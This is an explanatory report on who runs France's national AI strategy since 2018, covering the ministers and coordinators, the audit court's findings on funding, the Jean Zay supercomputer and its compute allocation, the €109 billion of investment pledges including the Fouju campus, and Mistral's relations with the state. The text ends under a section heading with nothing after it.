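# Who leads French AI policy: ministers, national coordinators, the Jean Zay supercomputer and Mistral

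## Who has directed French AI policy since 2018

Since March 2018, France has had a national AI strategy, which officials call the SNIA after its French initials. It provides public money for AI research, university courses and computing power, and for the use of AI by companies and public services. The president sets its direction, the economy ministry houses most of the officials who run it, and a junior minister for digital affairs answers for it in parliament. Anne Le Hénanff has been that minister since 12 October 2025. She still held the post when she appeared at a Senate hearing on 4 November 2026, as Molierac reported in *Souveraineté et emplois* (2026).

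### The strategy and its phases

In March 2018 the mathematician Cédric Villani, then a member of parliament, delivered a report on how France should approach AI, and President Emmanuel Macron announced the strategy the same month. The strategy had four aims: research and higher education, open data, help for the industries that AI would affect most, and an ethical framework. The Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, reviewed the whole policy in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (November 2025). It found that the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, focused mainly on research. It credited that phase with four research institutes, which held 150 chairs between them, and with the opening of the Jean Zay supercomputer in 2019. It also judged that about a third of Villani's recommendations were still largely unimplemented in 2025.

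The government announced phase two in November 2021 and mostly began it in 2023. All of its money came from France 2030, a €54 billion public investment plan that Macron had launched a month earlier. The purpose was now to spread AI through the economy. The 2021 priorities had not included generative AI, so after ChatGPT arrived, officials had to find money for it inside a budget that was already shrinking. They stopped some schemes and trimmed others. The largest, a set of university centres called IA Clusters, went from €450 million over seven years to €360 million over five.

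Macron announced phase three in February 2025, around the AI summit in Paris. It has four priorities: computing infrastructure, talent, faster adoption, and trustworthy AI. Details came out at the summit, at two trade and investment fairs in May and June, and in a plan for businesses in July. Investment of €109 billion, most of it private, was also announced at the summit. On 16 June 2026 the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, promised a further €655 million of public money, according to franceinfo's *La France va investir 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires* (2026).

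### How the authority divides

The president's power over the strategy is mostly the power to announce it, and Macron launched the SNIA, France 2030 and phase three himself. Others control the funding, and the court described how the government approved projects in phase two. Each month a strategic committee of officials prepared the administrations' positions, and a steering committee monitored the execution of the strategy. An interministerial committee on digital matters then considered the project. Once the project was approved, the secretariat-general for investment (SGPI), which manages France 2030, signed the formal decision. For projects above €15 million, the directors on the France 2030 executive committee also had to approve, and the prime minister had to agree. According to the court, that last step took several months.

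The minister delegate for AI, Le Hénanff, has no signature of her own in this chain. As a minister delegate, she is a junior minister working under Roland Lescure, the minister for the economy, finance and industrial, energy and digital sovereignty. A record of the Assemblée nationale shows that Lescure has answered a question on AI in the chamber himself and praised Le Hénanff's work on the subject in his answer.

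Other ministers are responsible for large parts of the policy. On the day of Lecornu's announcement, David Amiel, minister for public action and accounts, explained how the state would give its employees sovereign AI, meaning AI that does not depend on foreign suppliers, in an interview with Imperatrice (2026) for the news site Numerama, *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires*. The foreign ministry handles the diplomatic side. On 24 August 2026 the cabinet named Adrien Abecassis, until then at the Paris Peace Forum, as ambassador for digital affairs and AI. The foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, proposed him, according to Satellifacts' *Adrien Abecassis* (2026). In May 2026 a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence called Amiel and Le Hénanff to give the government's account jointly, as the Assemblée nationale's *Audition commune, ouverte à la presse, de M. David Amiel* (2026)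 records.

### The ministers

Six people have held the digital portfolio for any length of time since the strategy began.

| Minister | Title | In the post |
|---|---|---|
| Mounir Mahjoubi | Secretary of state for digital affairs | May 2017 – March 2019 |
| Cédric O | Secretary of state for digital affairs; from July 2020, for digital transition and electronic communications | March 2019 – May 2022 |
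| Jean-Noël Barrot | Minister delegate for digital transition and telecommunications (title in January 2023) | July 2022 – January 2024 |
| Marina Ferrari | Secretary of state for digital affairs | February – September 2024 |
| Clara Chappaz | Secretary of state, from December 2024 minister delegate, for AI and digital affairs | September 2024 – October 2025 |
| Anne Le Hénanff | Minister delegate for AI and digital affairs | Since 12 October 2025 |

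Mahjoubi was in office when Macron launched the strategy and when the first national coordinator started work, but he left a year later. Cédric O was in office for most of phase one. During his three years, an international jury chose the four research institutes, and the government moved coordination into the economy ministry and announced phase two. O later took a stake in the AI company Mistral. In May 2026, the inquiry into digital dependence also heard him as a former secretary of state (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O*, 2026).

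Barrot's best-documented AI decision was appointing a new national coordinator on 26 January 2023, which he and the research minister, Sylvie Retailleau, announced in a joint press release (Gouvernement français, 2023). The turn towards generative AI also happened during his tenure. He moved to European affairs in February 2024, became foreign minister that September, and still held that office in August 2026, so he has remained involved in AI policy from a more senior position.

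Ferrari held the post for about seven months, the last part in a caretaker government. In March 2024, a commission on AI gave Macron its proposals for the next stage of the policy. In May, Ferrari took part in a public debate on digital sovereignty at the economy ministry, which Acteurs publics covered in its *Édition spéciale numérique* (2024).

Chappaz was the first French minister with "artificial intelligence" in her title. She began under the minister for higher education and research. Three months later, a new government promoted her to minister delegate and moved her under the economy minister, in the same ministry as the coordinator. She also dealt with defence. In March 2025, a committee of deputies questioned her about AI and cyber security for its update of France's strategic review, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 55* (2025).

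Her main measure was Osez l'IA ("Dare to use AI"), a plan to spread the technology among businesses, which the government published on 1 July 2025 as *Le plan pour diffuser l'IA dans toutes les entreprises* (Gouvernement français, 2025). According to the plan, only 13% of small and medium-sized French firms had adopted AI. The government wants all large groups, 80% of small and medium-sized firms and half of the very smallest firms to use it by 2030. The means are modest compared with the targets: a network of 300 "AI ambassadors", an online training academy, state-backed loans, and a subsidy covering 40% of the cost of assessing what AI could do for a firm.

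On 5 October 2025, Lecornu formed a government in which Naïma Moutchou was responsible for AI, digital affairs and the civil service. It resigned the next morning. The government he formed on 12 October separated the portfolios again and gave Le Hénanff the title Chappaz had held. She presented her programme to the deputies on 13 January 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de Mme Anne Le Hénanff*, 2026) and discussed the government's strategy again before the Senate on 4 November. Molierac, who covered the Senate hearing for the parliamentary channel Public Sénat, presented sovereignty and jobs as the main issues and described the arrival of AI as an upheaval for digital security, competitiveness and employment.

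### The national coordinators

Ministers change often. The national AI coordinator, a civil servant, was supposed to provide continuity, but there have been breaks there too.

Bertrand Pailhès, the first coordinator, served from February 2018 to November 2019. His office was in the state's digital directorate (later renamed Dinum), a service of the prime minister. In March 2020 the government moved the job to the directorate-general for enterprise (DGE), inside the economy ministry, because the strategy's industrial side was growing. Renaud Vedel became coordinator that year. The move brought the coordinator closer to companies and further from the prime minister, the only member of the government who can settle disputes between ministries.

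Guillaume Avrin became national AI coordinator in January 2023. An engineer with a doctorate in robotics and neuroscience, he had worked on evaluating AI systems as head of the AI section at the national metrology and testing laboratory. He left in mid-2025 for Arlequin AI, a Paris start-up. ActuIA's *Guillaume Avrin steps down as national AI coordinator* puts his departure in June and credits him with mobilising over €1.5 billion of public investment. The article is an announcement of his new job, and the figure is generous. It is close to what the government first promised for phase two, which was about 50% more than it eventually programmed.

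In *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question to Le Hénanff published on 14 July 2026, the deputy Antoine Valentin wrote that the coordinator left in July 2025, that a successor, whom he did not name, arrived in March 2026, and that nobody steered the strategy in the eight months between. He attributed this to the Cour des comptes, but the report he cited dates from November 2025 and cannot have recorded an arrival four months later. ActuIA's article supports the start of the gap to within a month. The end date depends on Valentin's word, and he sits with a right-wing opposition group and was criticising the government. His claim that nobody steered the strategy also goes too far. The monthly committees had lost their chair, but the SGPI still signed the investments and the research institute Inria still coordinated the academic part.

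A coordinator can do a fair amount by persuasion. He chairs the strategic and steering committees and prepares projects for decision. The Ministère de l'Économie lists the routine work in an advertisement for a deputy coordinator: a spending dashboard, a map of funded organisations, consultations, and joint action plans with other departments on computing power, chips and training. The court described the team as very small, "essentially" one deputy.

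He cannot give orders to a ministry, a university or a funding agency, and he cannot release money. The armed forces ministry ran the defence part of phase one separately throughout, so €366 million, more than a quarter of the total, was outside his remit. Research is less separate, but Inria has coordinated it since June 2019 and higher education since April 2024. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau, Inria's deputy director for science, described this role to parliament's science and technology office (Opecst, *Où va l'IA*, 2026).

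### Advisers and neighbouring offices

Anne Bouverot has never been a minister, but she has probably influenced the strategy more than some ministers have. She chairs the board of the École normale supérieure, an elite university in Paris. She and the economist Philippe Aghion led the commission that reported to Macron in March 2024. She was then the president's special envoy for organising the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. The Assemblée nationale's *Table ronde, ouverte à la presse, sur le sommet de Paris* gives her that title.

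She now co-chairs the Council for AI and Digital Technology with Guillaume Poupard, a former head of the national cybersecurity agency. Chappaz announced the council on 12 June 2025 as the successor to an older advisory body on digital affairs, according to ActuIA's *The National Council for AI and Digital Technology Takes Over from CNNum*. It is an independent advisory body with no budget to distribute and no rules to enforce. The council's *Trombinoscope*, a page of portraits, shows fifteen members besides the two chairs, including the AI researcher François Chollet and four members of parliament. The Cour des comptes would like a broader body, with separate groups for AI users, developers, evaluators, and researchers and social partners who could anticipate AI's effects.

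AI inside the administration has a separate chain of command. Dinum ran that part of phase one, and in 2026 the government moved to replace Dinum with a new body, ARIANE. The coordinator works with the officials in this chain through the steering committee but has no authority over them.

### What the auditors found

The court's report is the best evidence on how this has worked. Its investigators spent March to May 2025 in about twenty public bodies and interviewed about fifty people. The departments concerned could respond to the draft in writing before the court finalised it, and the court held further hearings with some of them in September. Its figures for phase two stop at 30 June 2025.

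French announcements about AI funding tend to mix up programmed, committed and spent money. Programmed money is set aside in a plan. Committed money is what the state has bound itself to pay, usually by contract. Only the last column below shows money the state has paid out.

| € million | First planned | Finally programmed | Committed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase one, 2018–2022 | 1,527 | – | about 1,272 | – |
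| Phase two, 2023–2025 | about 1,560 | 1,055 | 830 | 289 |

The €1.3 billion usually cited as the cost of phase one is therefore an approximate figure for commitments. The responsible administrations had not kept a rigorous count of what they programmed, committed and spent, and had great difficulty reconstructing it when the auditors asked. The reconstructed figures show a shift towards research, which received €588 million instead of the planned €445 million. Support for the economy fell from €390 million to €114 million, and higher education below doctoral level received none of its planned €128 million.

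The accounts are better for phase two because a single plan funded everything. The final budget was a third below the amount announced in 2021. In the court's summary, the 35% figure for the use of credits is the share of committed money paid out by 30 June 2025. The amount paid out was about 27% of the whole programmed budget. Much of the low spending is due to slow starts. The IA Clusters were the most expensive scheme of the phase, and the state made its first commitments to them in November 2024, three years after announcing them. By mid-2025 they had received €61 million of their €360 million.

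The distribution of the budget is harder to excuse than the delay. The phase was meant to carry AI into the economy, but helping companies adopt it accounted for €10 million, or 1% of the budget, while research and higher education took 65%. This was not the policy the government had described, though there is a case for it, since France's strength was in research and companies need trained people before they can use much AI.

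Official totals need the same care. In its press kit for phase three, *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025), the Gouvernement français put investment since 2018 at more than €2.5 billion. This may be the sum of the amounts planned for phase one and finally programmed for phase two, which is €2.58 billion. Commitments were still about €2.1 billion several months later. The €2.4 billion in a Sénat report from the 2025–2026 session matches the sum of the court's rounded figures, €1.3 billion committed in phase one and €1.1 billion programmed for phase two, but the unrounded amounts add up to about €2.3 billion. A larger figure, €3.4 billion committed by the end of 2024, covers AI projects across all of France 2030, including those that belong to other strategies.

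The court did not call the strategy a failure. France rose from thirteenth to fifth place in the Global AI Index, a ranking of countries, between September 2024 and September 2025, and the number of French AI start-ups had doubled since 2021, to more than a thousand. It is unclear how much of this the strategy caused, because the state did not thoroughly evaluate the first two phases before starting the third. So little of phase two's money had been paid out by mid-2025 that it can hardly explain much of the improvement.

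The court's criticism of governance was blunter. More than twenty bodies had a direct part in running phase one, some without clearly defined duties, and the arrangements for phase two "remained complex". The court asked the government to replace the national coordinator with a secretariat-general for AI, directly under the prime minister, by the end of 2025. The new office would have authority over the other bodies, a proper staff drawn from several ministries, and charge of the whole budget. This would reverse the move of March 2020 and add powers that Pailhès never had. The economy ministry would lose its hold on the policy, and the secretariat would be exposed to every change of government, of which France had several in 2024 and 2025. If Valentin's dates are right, the government filled the old post in March 2026, three months after the court's deadline for abolishing it.

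## Computing power and money: Jean Zay and the €109 billion

GENCI, a publicly owned company, buys France's national research supercomputers and allocates time on them. The national AI coordinator makes plans for computing power but has none to allocate. GENCI's five shareholders are the research ministry, the research organisations CNRS, CEA and Inria, and France Universités, which represents the universities. Mickaël Krajecki has headed the company since February 2026. GENCI's *Annual Report* for 2025 lists a combined peak speed of more than 237 petaflop/s for its three machines (one petaflop/s is a million billion operations per second). Jean Zay, the national supercomputer for AI research, provides over half of that.

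### How researchers and companies get computing time

GENCI bought Jean Zay. IDRIS, a CNRS computing centre in Orsay, near Paris, runs it. The CNRS alone pays the electricity bill, which the Cour des comptes put at about €3.4 million for 2025. It also employs engineers who help users adapt their programs to the machine, partly with money from the national AI strategy.

Applicants request computing time through eDARI, a website that serves all three national centres. They first ask for a number of hours on a particular machine and, once approved, apply for a user account. An allocation is free, lasts a year and can be renewed. In return, the research must be open and lead to at least one publication by the end of the period. Companies can also apply if they have a SIRET number, which identifies a business establishment registered in France. About 14% of applications come from industry.

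GENCI examines larger requests more closely. Projects that need up to 50,000 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip working for one hour) can apply for a "dynamic" allocation at any time of year. These allocations are easier to get and are open to doctoral and master's students. Larger projects compete twice a year for "regular" allocations. These require a scientific and technical evaluation, and students cannot apply.

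In 2024 GENCI added "strategic" allocations for training large AI models. Projects that a committee considers important for national sovereignty receive hundreds of thousands of GPU hours on the newest part of Jean Zay over two or three months. GENCI tested the scheme on six projects. The start-up pyannoteAI trained a model that identifies who is speaking at each moment of a recording, which the state plans to use in its videoconferencing tool. The software company Linagora trained three language models with between 1 billion and 15 billion parameters.

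These rules exclude companies that want free hours but intend to keep their results secret, and foreign laboratories with no establishment in France. For everyone else, the main obstacle is a shortage of computing time. Applicants requested 171 million GPU hours from the three centres in 2025. If every GPU that GENCI lists had run nonstop all year, they would have delivered about 47 million. The director of IDRIS puts demand for Jean Zay's newest chips at two to three times capacity, and the Cour des comptes puts it at more than five times.

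The chair of GENCI's evaluation committee nevertheless writes that the vast majority of requests were met. Probably most applicants get some computing hours and many get fewer than they asked for. A partial allocation is tolerable for a series of small experiments, but a team training one large model needs most of its hours in a single block.

### From 16 to 126 petaflop/s

Jean Zay opened in 2019 with a peak speed of 16 petaflop/s, when the American machine Summit reached 200 and Switzerland's Piz Daint 25. Data Center Dynamics' *France's Jean Zay supercomputer to get upgrade* reports that Jean Zay originally had 1,044 GPUs, all Nvidia V100s. GENCI extended the machine twice in 2020 and again in 2022, and each time requests exceeded the new capacity.

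| | GPUs | Peak speed (petaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening, 2019 | 1,044 V100 | 16 |
| After the third extension, 2022 | 3,152 V100 and A100 | 37 |
| After the fourth extension, 2025 | 1,832 V100, 416 A100 and 1,456 H100 | 126 |

The fourth extension followed an announcement by Macron at the VivaTech trade fair in 2023, according to GENCI's review of 2025. When the CNRS named the French manufacturer Eviden as the supplier, it expected the new chips to be fully available in early summer 2024. A few teams used them that year in a test phase for ten very large projects. The extension was officially inaugurated in May 2025, and GENCI dates full operation to December 2025.

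The extension cost €45 million, of which €40 million came from the national AI strategy and €5 million from GENCI. That is about €31,000 for each H100, including the equipment around it. By mid-2025, the state had paid out nearly all of its share, but only 15% of the other money committed to generative AI and computing in phase two had reached its recipients.

The best-known model trained on Jean Zay is BLOOM, an open-weight language model with 176 billion parameters that covers 46 human languages. More than a thousand researchers worked on it in a project called BigScience, which the company Hugging Face coordinated. They trained it between March and July 2022 on 384 of the machine's 416 A100 chips, using about 1.1 million GPU hours.

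The Cour des comptes calls BLOOM a scientific success that performed similarly to OpenAI's GPT-3. It regrets that France did not turn the project into an innovation like ChatGPT, and blames a lack of strong governance that could have brought in companies and enough money. This criticism is partly fair, but GPT-3 was already two years old when BLOOM came out. OpenAI had spent much of that time training its models to follow instructions, so a consortium formed in the summer of 2022 would have started well behind.

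### How large a model Jean Zay could train

A rough calculation gives the scale of the machine today. Suppose that a team wants to train a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The extension has 1,456 H100 chips. Data Center Dynamics' *Eviden to upgrade France's Jean Zay supercomputer with Nvidia H100 GPUs* describes 364 servers with four chips each, which confirms the number. Each chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. If the training run achieves 40% of that speed:

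- 1,456 × 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 5.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second
- 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (5.8 × 10<sup>17</sup>) ≈ 17.4 million seconds, or about 200 days

The official 126 petaflop/s would give a much longer time, but that figure is for the more precise and slower arithmetic of scientific simulation.

The calculation assumes that one project has the whole extension to itself and that nothing breaks down. Its 40% efficiency is also a little high. Training BLOOM took about 3.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Its chips therefore averaged about 32% of their peak speed over the whole training period. At that rate the larger run would take 250 days.

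GENCI would be very unlikely to grant such a request. Using the whole extension for 200 days would take about 7 million GPU hours, more than half of what it can deliver in a year. The ten test-phase projects used 3.8 million in total. A strategic allocation of 500,000 hours would provide about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, enough to train a model that needs nearly twice as much computing as BLOOM.

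Private clusters are far larger. In 2024, Elon Musk's xAI had 100,000 H100s in one data centre in Memphis, and the largest commercial clusters have grown considerably since then. Under the same assumptions, xAI's 100,000 H100s would finish the 10<sup>25</sup> run in about three days. Jean Zay is good for academic research and for start-ups with modest models, but it cannot support a laboratory that wants to compete at the frontier.

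### Alice Recoque and the limits of public purchasing

The next public machine, Alice Recoque, is due to exceed one exaflop/s, or 1,000 petaflop/s. Its €554 million budget covers five years of operation. EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing body, is paying part of this, and a consortium of France, the Netherlands and Greece is paying the rest. In November 2025 they chose Eviden, now called Bull, to build the machine. It will use graphics chips from the American company AMD and processors from the European company SiPearl.

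The CEA will house Alice Recoque in its computing centre. By the end of 2025, it had finished most of the building work there, including an extra 24 megawatts of electrical capacity. GENCI has scheduled installation to start in the last quarter of 2026 and production at the end of 2027, so researchers will depend on Jean Zay for at least another year. Jean Zay's oldest parts date from 2019 and need replacing, but one of GENCI's shareholders describes the budget for this in the annual report as "highly uncertain".

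According to the Cour des comptes, the state cannot keep buying ever larger public machines indefinitely. The European Union's next step is "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and it has planned a €20 billion fund for them. The court concludes that the state will no longer be able to finance most of this infrastructure. Until now, governments have mainly had to decide how to open public machines to private users. As private machines are built partly with public money, governments will have to settle how researchers and other companies can use them. The court wants large new public-private partnerships for this purpose but leaves the terms open, including the hourly price and who gets priority when capacity runs short.

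### What the €109 billion consists of

Macron announced the €109 billion on the eve of the Paris summit in February 2025. He called it France's equivalent of Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre project announced a few weeks earlier. The figure is a total of separate pledges by investors, to be spent over several years with no single timetable.

The United Arab Emirates made the largest pledge, €30 billion to €50 billion for a one-gigawatt data-centre campus. Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager, promised €20 billion by 2030, most of it for data centres that its subsidiary Data4 would develop. Fluidstack, a cloud company founded in Britain, announced €10 billion for a one-gigawatt supercomputer. Amazon pledged about €6 billion and the French telecoms group Iliad €3 billion. These five pledges total about €89 billion if the Emirati one is counted at its upper limit. Much of the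 rest came from other foreign companies, including the American data-centre operators Digital Realty and Equinix.

Nearly all of the €109 billion is private money or comes from foreign investment funds. The French state takes part mainly through Bpifrance, its public investment bank, which is a partner in the Emirati campus. Neither the coordinator nor GENCI can allocate any of the money.

Macron's main selling point was electricity. He told the summit that investors had no need to drill for energy in France and could "plug, baby, plug". Data centres need a large and steady supply, and many of their customers want it to be low-carbon. Nuclear reactors produce about two-thirds of French electricity, and in 2024 the country exported 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported. The largest planned campus would use about 7.4 terawatt-hours a year if it ran constantly at the 850 megawatts that the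 regional environmental authority expects. France therefore has enough electricity for several such sites, but connecting them to the high-voltage grid quickly is harder.

### The Fouju campus and other sites

The Emirati pledge became Campus IA, a €50 billion project at Fouju, a village of about 650 people south-east of Paris. *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, an AFP report in Terra Daily from June 2026, lists the backers as the Emirati fund MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia. They plan eleven data-centre buildings, each 20 metres high. Fouju would draw roughly 300 times as much power as Jean Zay, which averaged about 2.7 megawatts in 2025.

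The project has moved quickly through the early stages. A first public consultation ran from 13 October to 23 November 2025, according to the national commission for public debate (CNDP, 2026). It covered about a dozen data centres on some 70 hectares, with a connection to two 400-kilovolt lines. On 26 January 2026 the developers signed a contract for a fast-track connection with RTE, which runs the high-voltage grid. The formal public inquiry followed from 30 April to 30 May. The building permit under examination covered only the first three data centres and the facilities around them, according to *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), a timeline from the local association of communes, Brie des Rivières et Châteaux.

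In June 2026 the developers gave the construction group Eiffage a contract worth more than €120 million for a 1.4-gigawatt substation and shared infrastructure. *Campus AI* (2026), an announcement by Eiffage's own subsidiary Clemessy, describes the contract as the start of the project's operational phase. The contract is a firm order, but it amounts to only about 0.25% of the €50 billion. The first phase at Fouju is due for completion in 2028.

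It could also be late. Opponents had brought six legal challenges by 23 October 2026, according to Blot (2026) in *Réduire l'empreinte environnementale et climatique d'un méga centre de données*. The local environmental group FNE 77 objects to the 613 backup generators, which will need regular testing, and to the 680 cooling systems, which it fears could release persistent chemicals. The mayor expects several million euros a year in tax for a commune with an annual budget of €650,000. He also argues that other projects for the same land would have brought more road traffic. The backers promise only 300 to 500 jobs, or at best one for every €100 million invested.

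A computing centre planned at Alixan, in the south-east, also remains uncertain despite having a permit. The mayor granted the permit to the French cloud company Sesterce on 18 December 2025, but in June 2026 environmental groups and local residents asked a judge to suspend it (Tribunal administratif de Grenoble, 2026). Mistral is also building its own data centres, and some of that capacity should arrive well before Fouju's.

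### Whether the total means much

One of the two complaints critics make about the €109 billion is that it adds up intentions. Investors can delay a pledge, reduce it or count in it something they would have built anyway, and nobody owes the French state the difference. The largest component, Fouju, supports this complaint so far. After almost two years, it has a grid contract and a builder for its substation, but its first data centres are still some two years away. This is normal for a project of its size, and it would be unfair to call the pledge empty. But the €109 billion should not appear in a list of French AI spending beside the €289 million that the state had paid out for phase two by mid-2025.

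The other complaint concerns ownership and the use of local land and power. Arnaud Saint-Martin, a deputy from the left-wing opposition, asked the economy minister about the agreement with the Emirates and the loss of 70 hectares of land (Assemblée nationale's *Centre de données à Fouju*). Arnaud Bonnet, an ecologist deputy, told the chamber that the village would soon consume as much electricity as a nuclear reactor produces (Assemblée nationale's *Implantation d'un datacenter en Seine-et-Marne*). That is about right for the smallest French reactors. France would supply the land and the power, while foreign investors would own much of the campus and an American company would probably supply the chips.

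The government argues that this is the realistic way to get large clusters built in France. The state cannot pay for them, as the Cour des comptes agrees, and the involvement of Bpifrance and Mistral at Fouju gives French partners a share. Public machines also depend on American suppliers. Jean Zay's latest extension, which the CNRS described as a step towards sovereign AI, uses 1,456 Nvidia chips. Still, a data centre in France does little for French researchers or start-ups unless they can afford to use it. The government would have a stronger case if it had obtained guaranteed computing hours for them in return for land, grid access and public investment.

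### The €655 million

Public money for the third phase has been much harder to find than private pledges. In November 2025 the Cour des comptes judged that the amounts announced for it were far below those of the first two phases. The announced amounts also included €70 million for speeding up investment in computing and €100 million for French cloud providers, which were already part of the government's separate cloud strategy.

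Lecornu responded in June 2026 by promising €655 million, more than the whole budget of Alice Recoque and about 60% of what the state planned for phase two. The same day, he announced that a million public employees would get a conversational AI tool, according to franceinfo.

The government presented its 2027 budget bill on 1 October. *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA* (Boero, 2026), on the technology site Clubic, found that the bill had no article on AI and that the €655 million did not clearly appear in it. This does not prove that the government has dropped the promise. French budgets group money by ministry and programme, so AI spending can sit inside France 2030 or a research budget without a separate line, and the government may intend to spread it over several years. But spending from phase one proved hard to trace, and if the €655 million has no separate line, parliament will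 have the same difficulty checking whether it is new money and how much the state pays out.

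## Mistral and the French state

Mistral AI, a Paris company, trains language models and sells them mainly to businesses and public bodies. Politicians and journalists treat it as France's national champion in AI, an informal status that in practice consists of publicity from the president, investment by Bpifrance, government and defence contracts, and a place in the Fouju data-centre project. The publicity has been extensive, but the state's orders are modest so far, and foreign investors have led every funding round.

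### Three researchers and a president

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral on 28 April 2023. Mensch, the chief executive, came from Google's DeepMind laboratory, where he co-wrote a 2022 study known as Chinchilla. It found that developers were building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Lample, now chief scientist, and Lacroix had worked at Meta on LLaMA, a family of fairly small models trained on a lot of text, an approach that suited a start-up with little computing power.

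Mensch gave his own account of Mistral's founding under oath on 12 May 2026 to the parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he said that working for large American companies had convinced the founders that an oligopoly was forming. They began with about fifteen people, mostly researchers, in France and England, and Mistral had 1,000 employees by the time of the hearing. They gave their first model away for anyone to modify and run, which Mensch described as a technique for displacing established companies.

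Macron promoted Mistral himself, urging television viewers just before the Paris summit in February 2025 to download its chatbot, Le Chat, rather than ChatGPT. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026) describes the company as the standard-bearer he chose for French innovation. He had few other companies to choose from, and Isabelle Rauch, who chaired Mensch's hearing, remarked that all of Mistral's main competitors came from outside Europe.

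### Cédric O's stake

Cédric O advised Macron and the prime minister on the digital economy before becoming digital minister, and left the government in May 2022. Eleven months later he was a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral, through his consultancy Nopeunteo. He also advised the company on public affairs until February 2024. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026) records that the inquiry's chairman, Philippe Latombe, set out these dates when O testified on 13 May 2026.

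The objection is that O, a former minister, used his contacts and his knowledge of government to help a company in which he had a financial interest, while Europe was negotiating rules for that company's products. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, told O that his position on the AI Act seemed to have changed as he moved from the government to Mistral. He answered that his positions had not changed "one iota" and offered to send her quotations. He added that the provisions he objected to entered the negotiations only in September 2023.

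O's answer addresses the charge that he changed his mind, but not the conflict of interest, because someone can hold a sincere opinion for years and still profit when the government adopts it. His dates also weaken the answer. If the disputed provisions appeared in September 2023, he was already a Mistral shareholder when he first took a position on them, so only his general attitude to regulation can have stayed the same. The deputies did not ask what his stake was worth or whom he had approached on Mistral's behalf, and he did not say. Nothing in the hearing showed that he had broken a rule.

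O has since founded another AI company, which sells educational products to parents and has about thirty employees.

### Who paid for Mistral

| Date | Amount raised | Valuation | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105 million | about €240 million | Lightspeed (US) |
| December 2023 | €385 million | about €1.9 billion | Andreessen Horowitz (US) |
| June 2024 | €600 million, partly debt | about €5.8 billion | General Catalyst (US) |
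| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion | ASML (Netherlands) |
| September 2026 | €3 billion | over €21 billion | Samsung (South Korea), with the Scaleup Europe Fund and PSG Equity |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from press reports of the time, and those for the last two rounds come from Stanciuc (2026), *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*. ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion in the 2025 round for about 11% of Mistral. Investors in the 2026 round received at most about 14% for their €3 billion.

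Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists the investors in the latest funding round. Bpifrance took part, as did BNP Paribas, ASML, Nvidia and the three American firms that had led the early rounds. BlackRock, the private equity firm Advent and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg became shareholders. The list does not give individual stakes, so it does not show how much of Mistral the French state owns through Bpifrance.

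Le Hénanff told the inquiry on 20 May 2026 that French companies run into difficulty once they need to raise €100 million, €200 million or €300 million (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 46*, 2026). She said that European savers put too little into risky assets, markets are fragmented and European funds are too small, so investors from outside Europe take over the funding. She argued that companies also decide at this stage where to locate and how to expand.

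Mistral's early history supports her account. The company needed more than €100 million in its first round, and American firms led its first three rounds. Mensch told the deputies that he would gladly have taken European venture capital, but there was none. The two later rounds fit her account less well, since a Dutch manufacturer led one and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up, co-led the other. But Mistral was already worth several billion euros by then, and the fund has only about €5 billion, so it cannot take a large part in many rounds of this size.

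### Revenue and computing capacity

In May 2026 Mensch was aiming for €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year. He did not specify whether he meant sales for the whole year or an annual rate reached in December. France accounted for about 30% of sales, and Europe as a whole for 75%.

Mistral was also spending €1 billion on research and development in 2026. Mensch said a company operating at scale makes a gross margin of about 50% on hosted AI services. If that held for all of Mistral's sales, meeting the revenue target would pay for only about half of its research, and investors would have to cover the rest.

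Mistral's data centres are growing quickly from a small base. Mensch said the company often builds 40-megawatt clusters, has a 25-megawatt one in Sweden and plans an 80-megawatt centre in France for 2027. He also said Mistral owned the largest computing cluster in France.

Mistral trained its newest large model, Mistral Large 4, on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs in its own European data centres. The training took about two months, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026), a Taiwanese report. Each of these chips can perform about 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier for Jean Zay:

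- 3,800 × 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 3.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, about 6.5 times the speed of Jean Zay's newest extension
- over 60 days, about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which would take that extension about thirteen months

The second figure is an upper estimate because the chips probably did not all run for the full two months. But it shows why Mistral no longer needs public machines.

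Mensch wants one gigawatt of capacity by 2029. He estimates this will cost $50 billion over five years, more than ten times what Mistral raised in September, so the company will have to borrow heavily or rent from others. The Fouju campus could provide some of the capacity, although Mensch called Mistral's role there "very minor" and its stake tiny. Part of the campus would supply Mistral, and another part would supply the hyperscalers, the giant, mostly American cloud companies. Mensch argued that the foreign capital was acceptable because Bpifrance had a seat on the board.

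### The state as a customer

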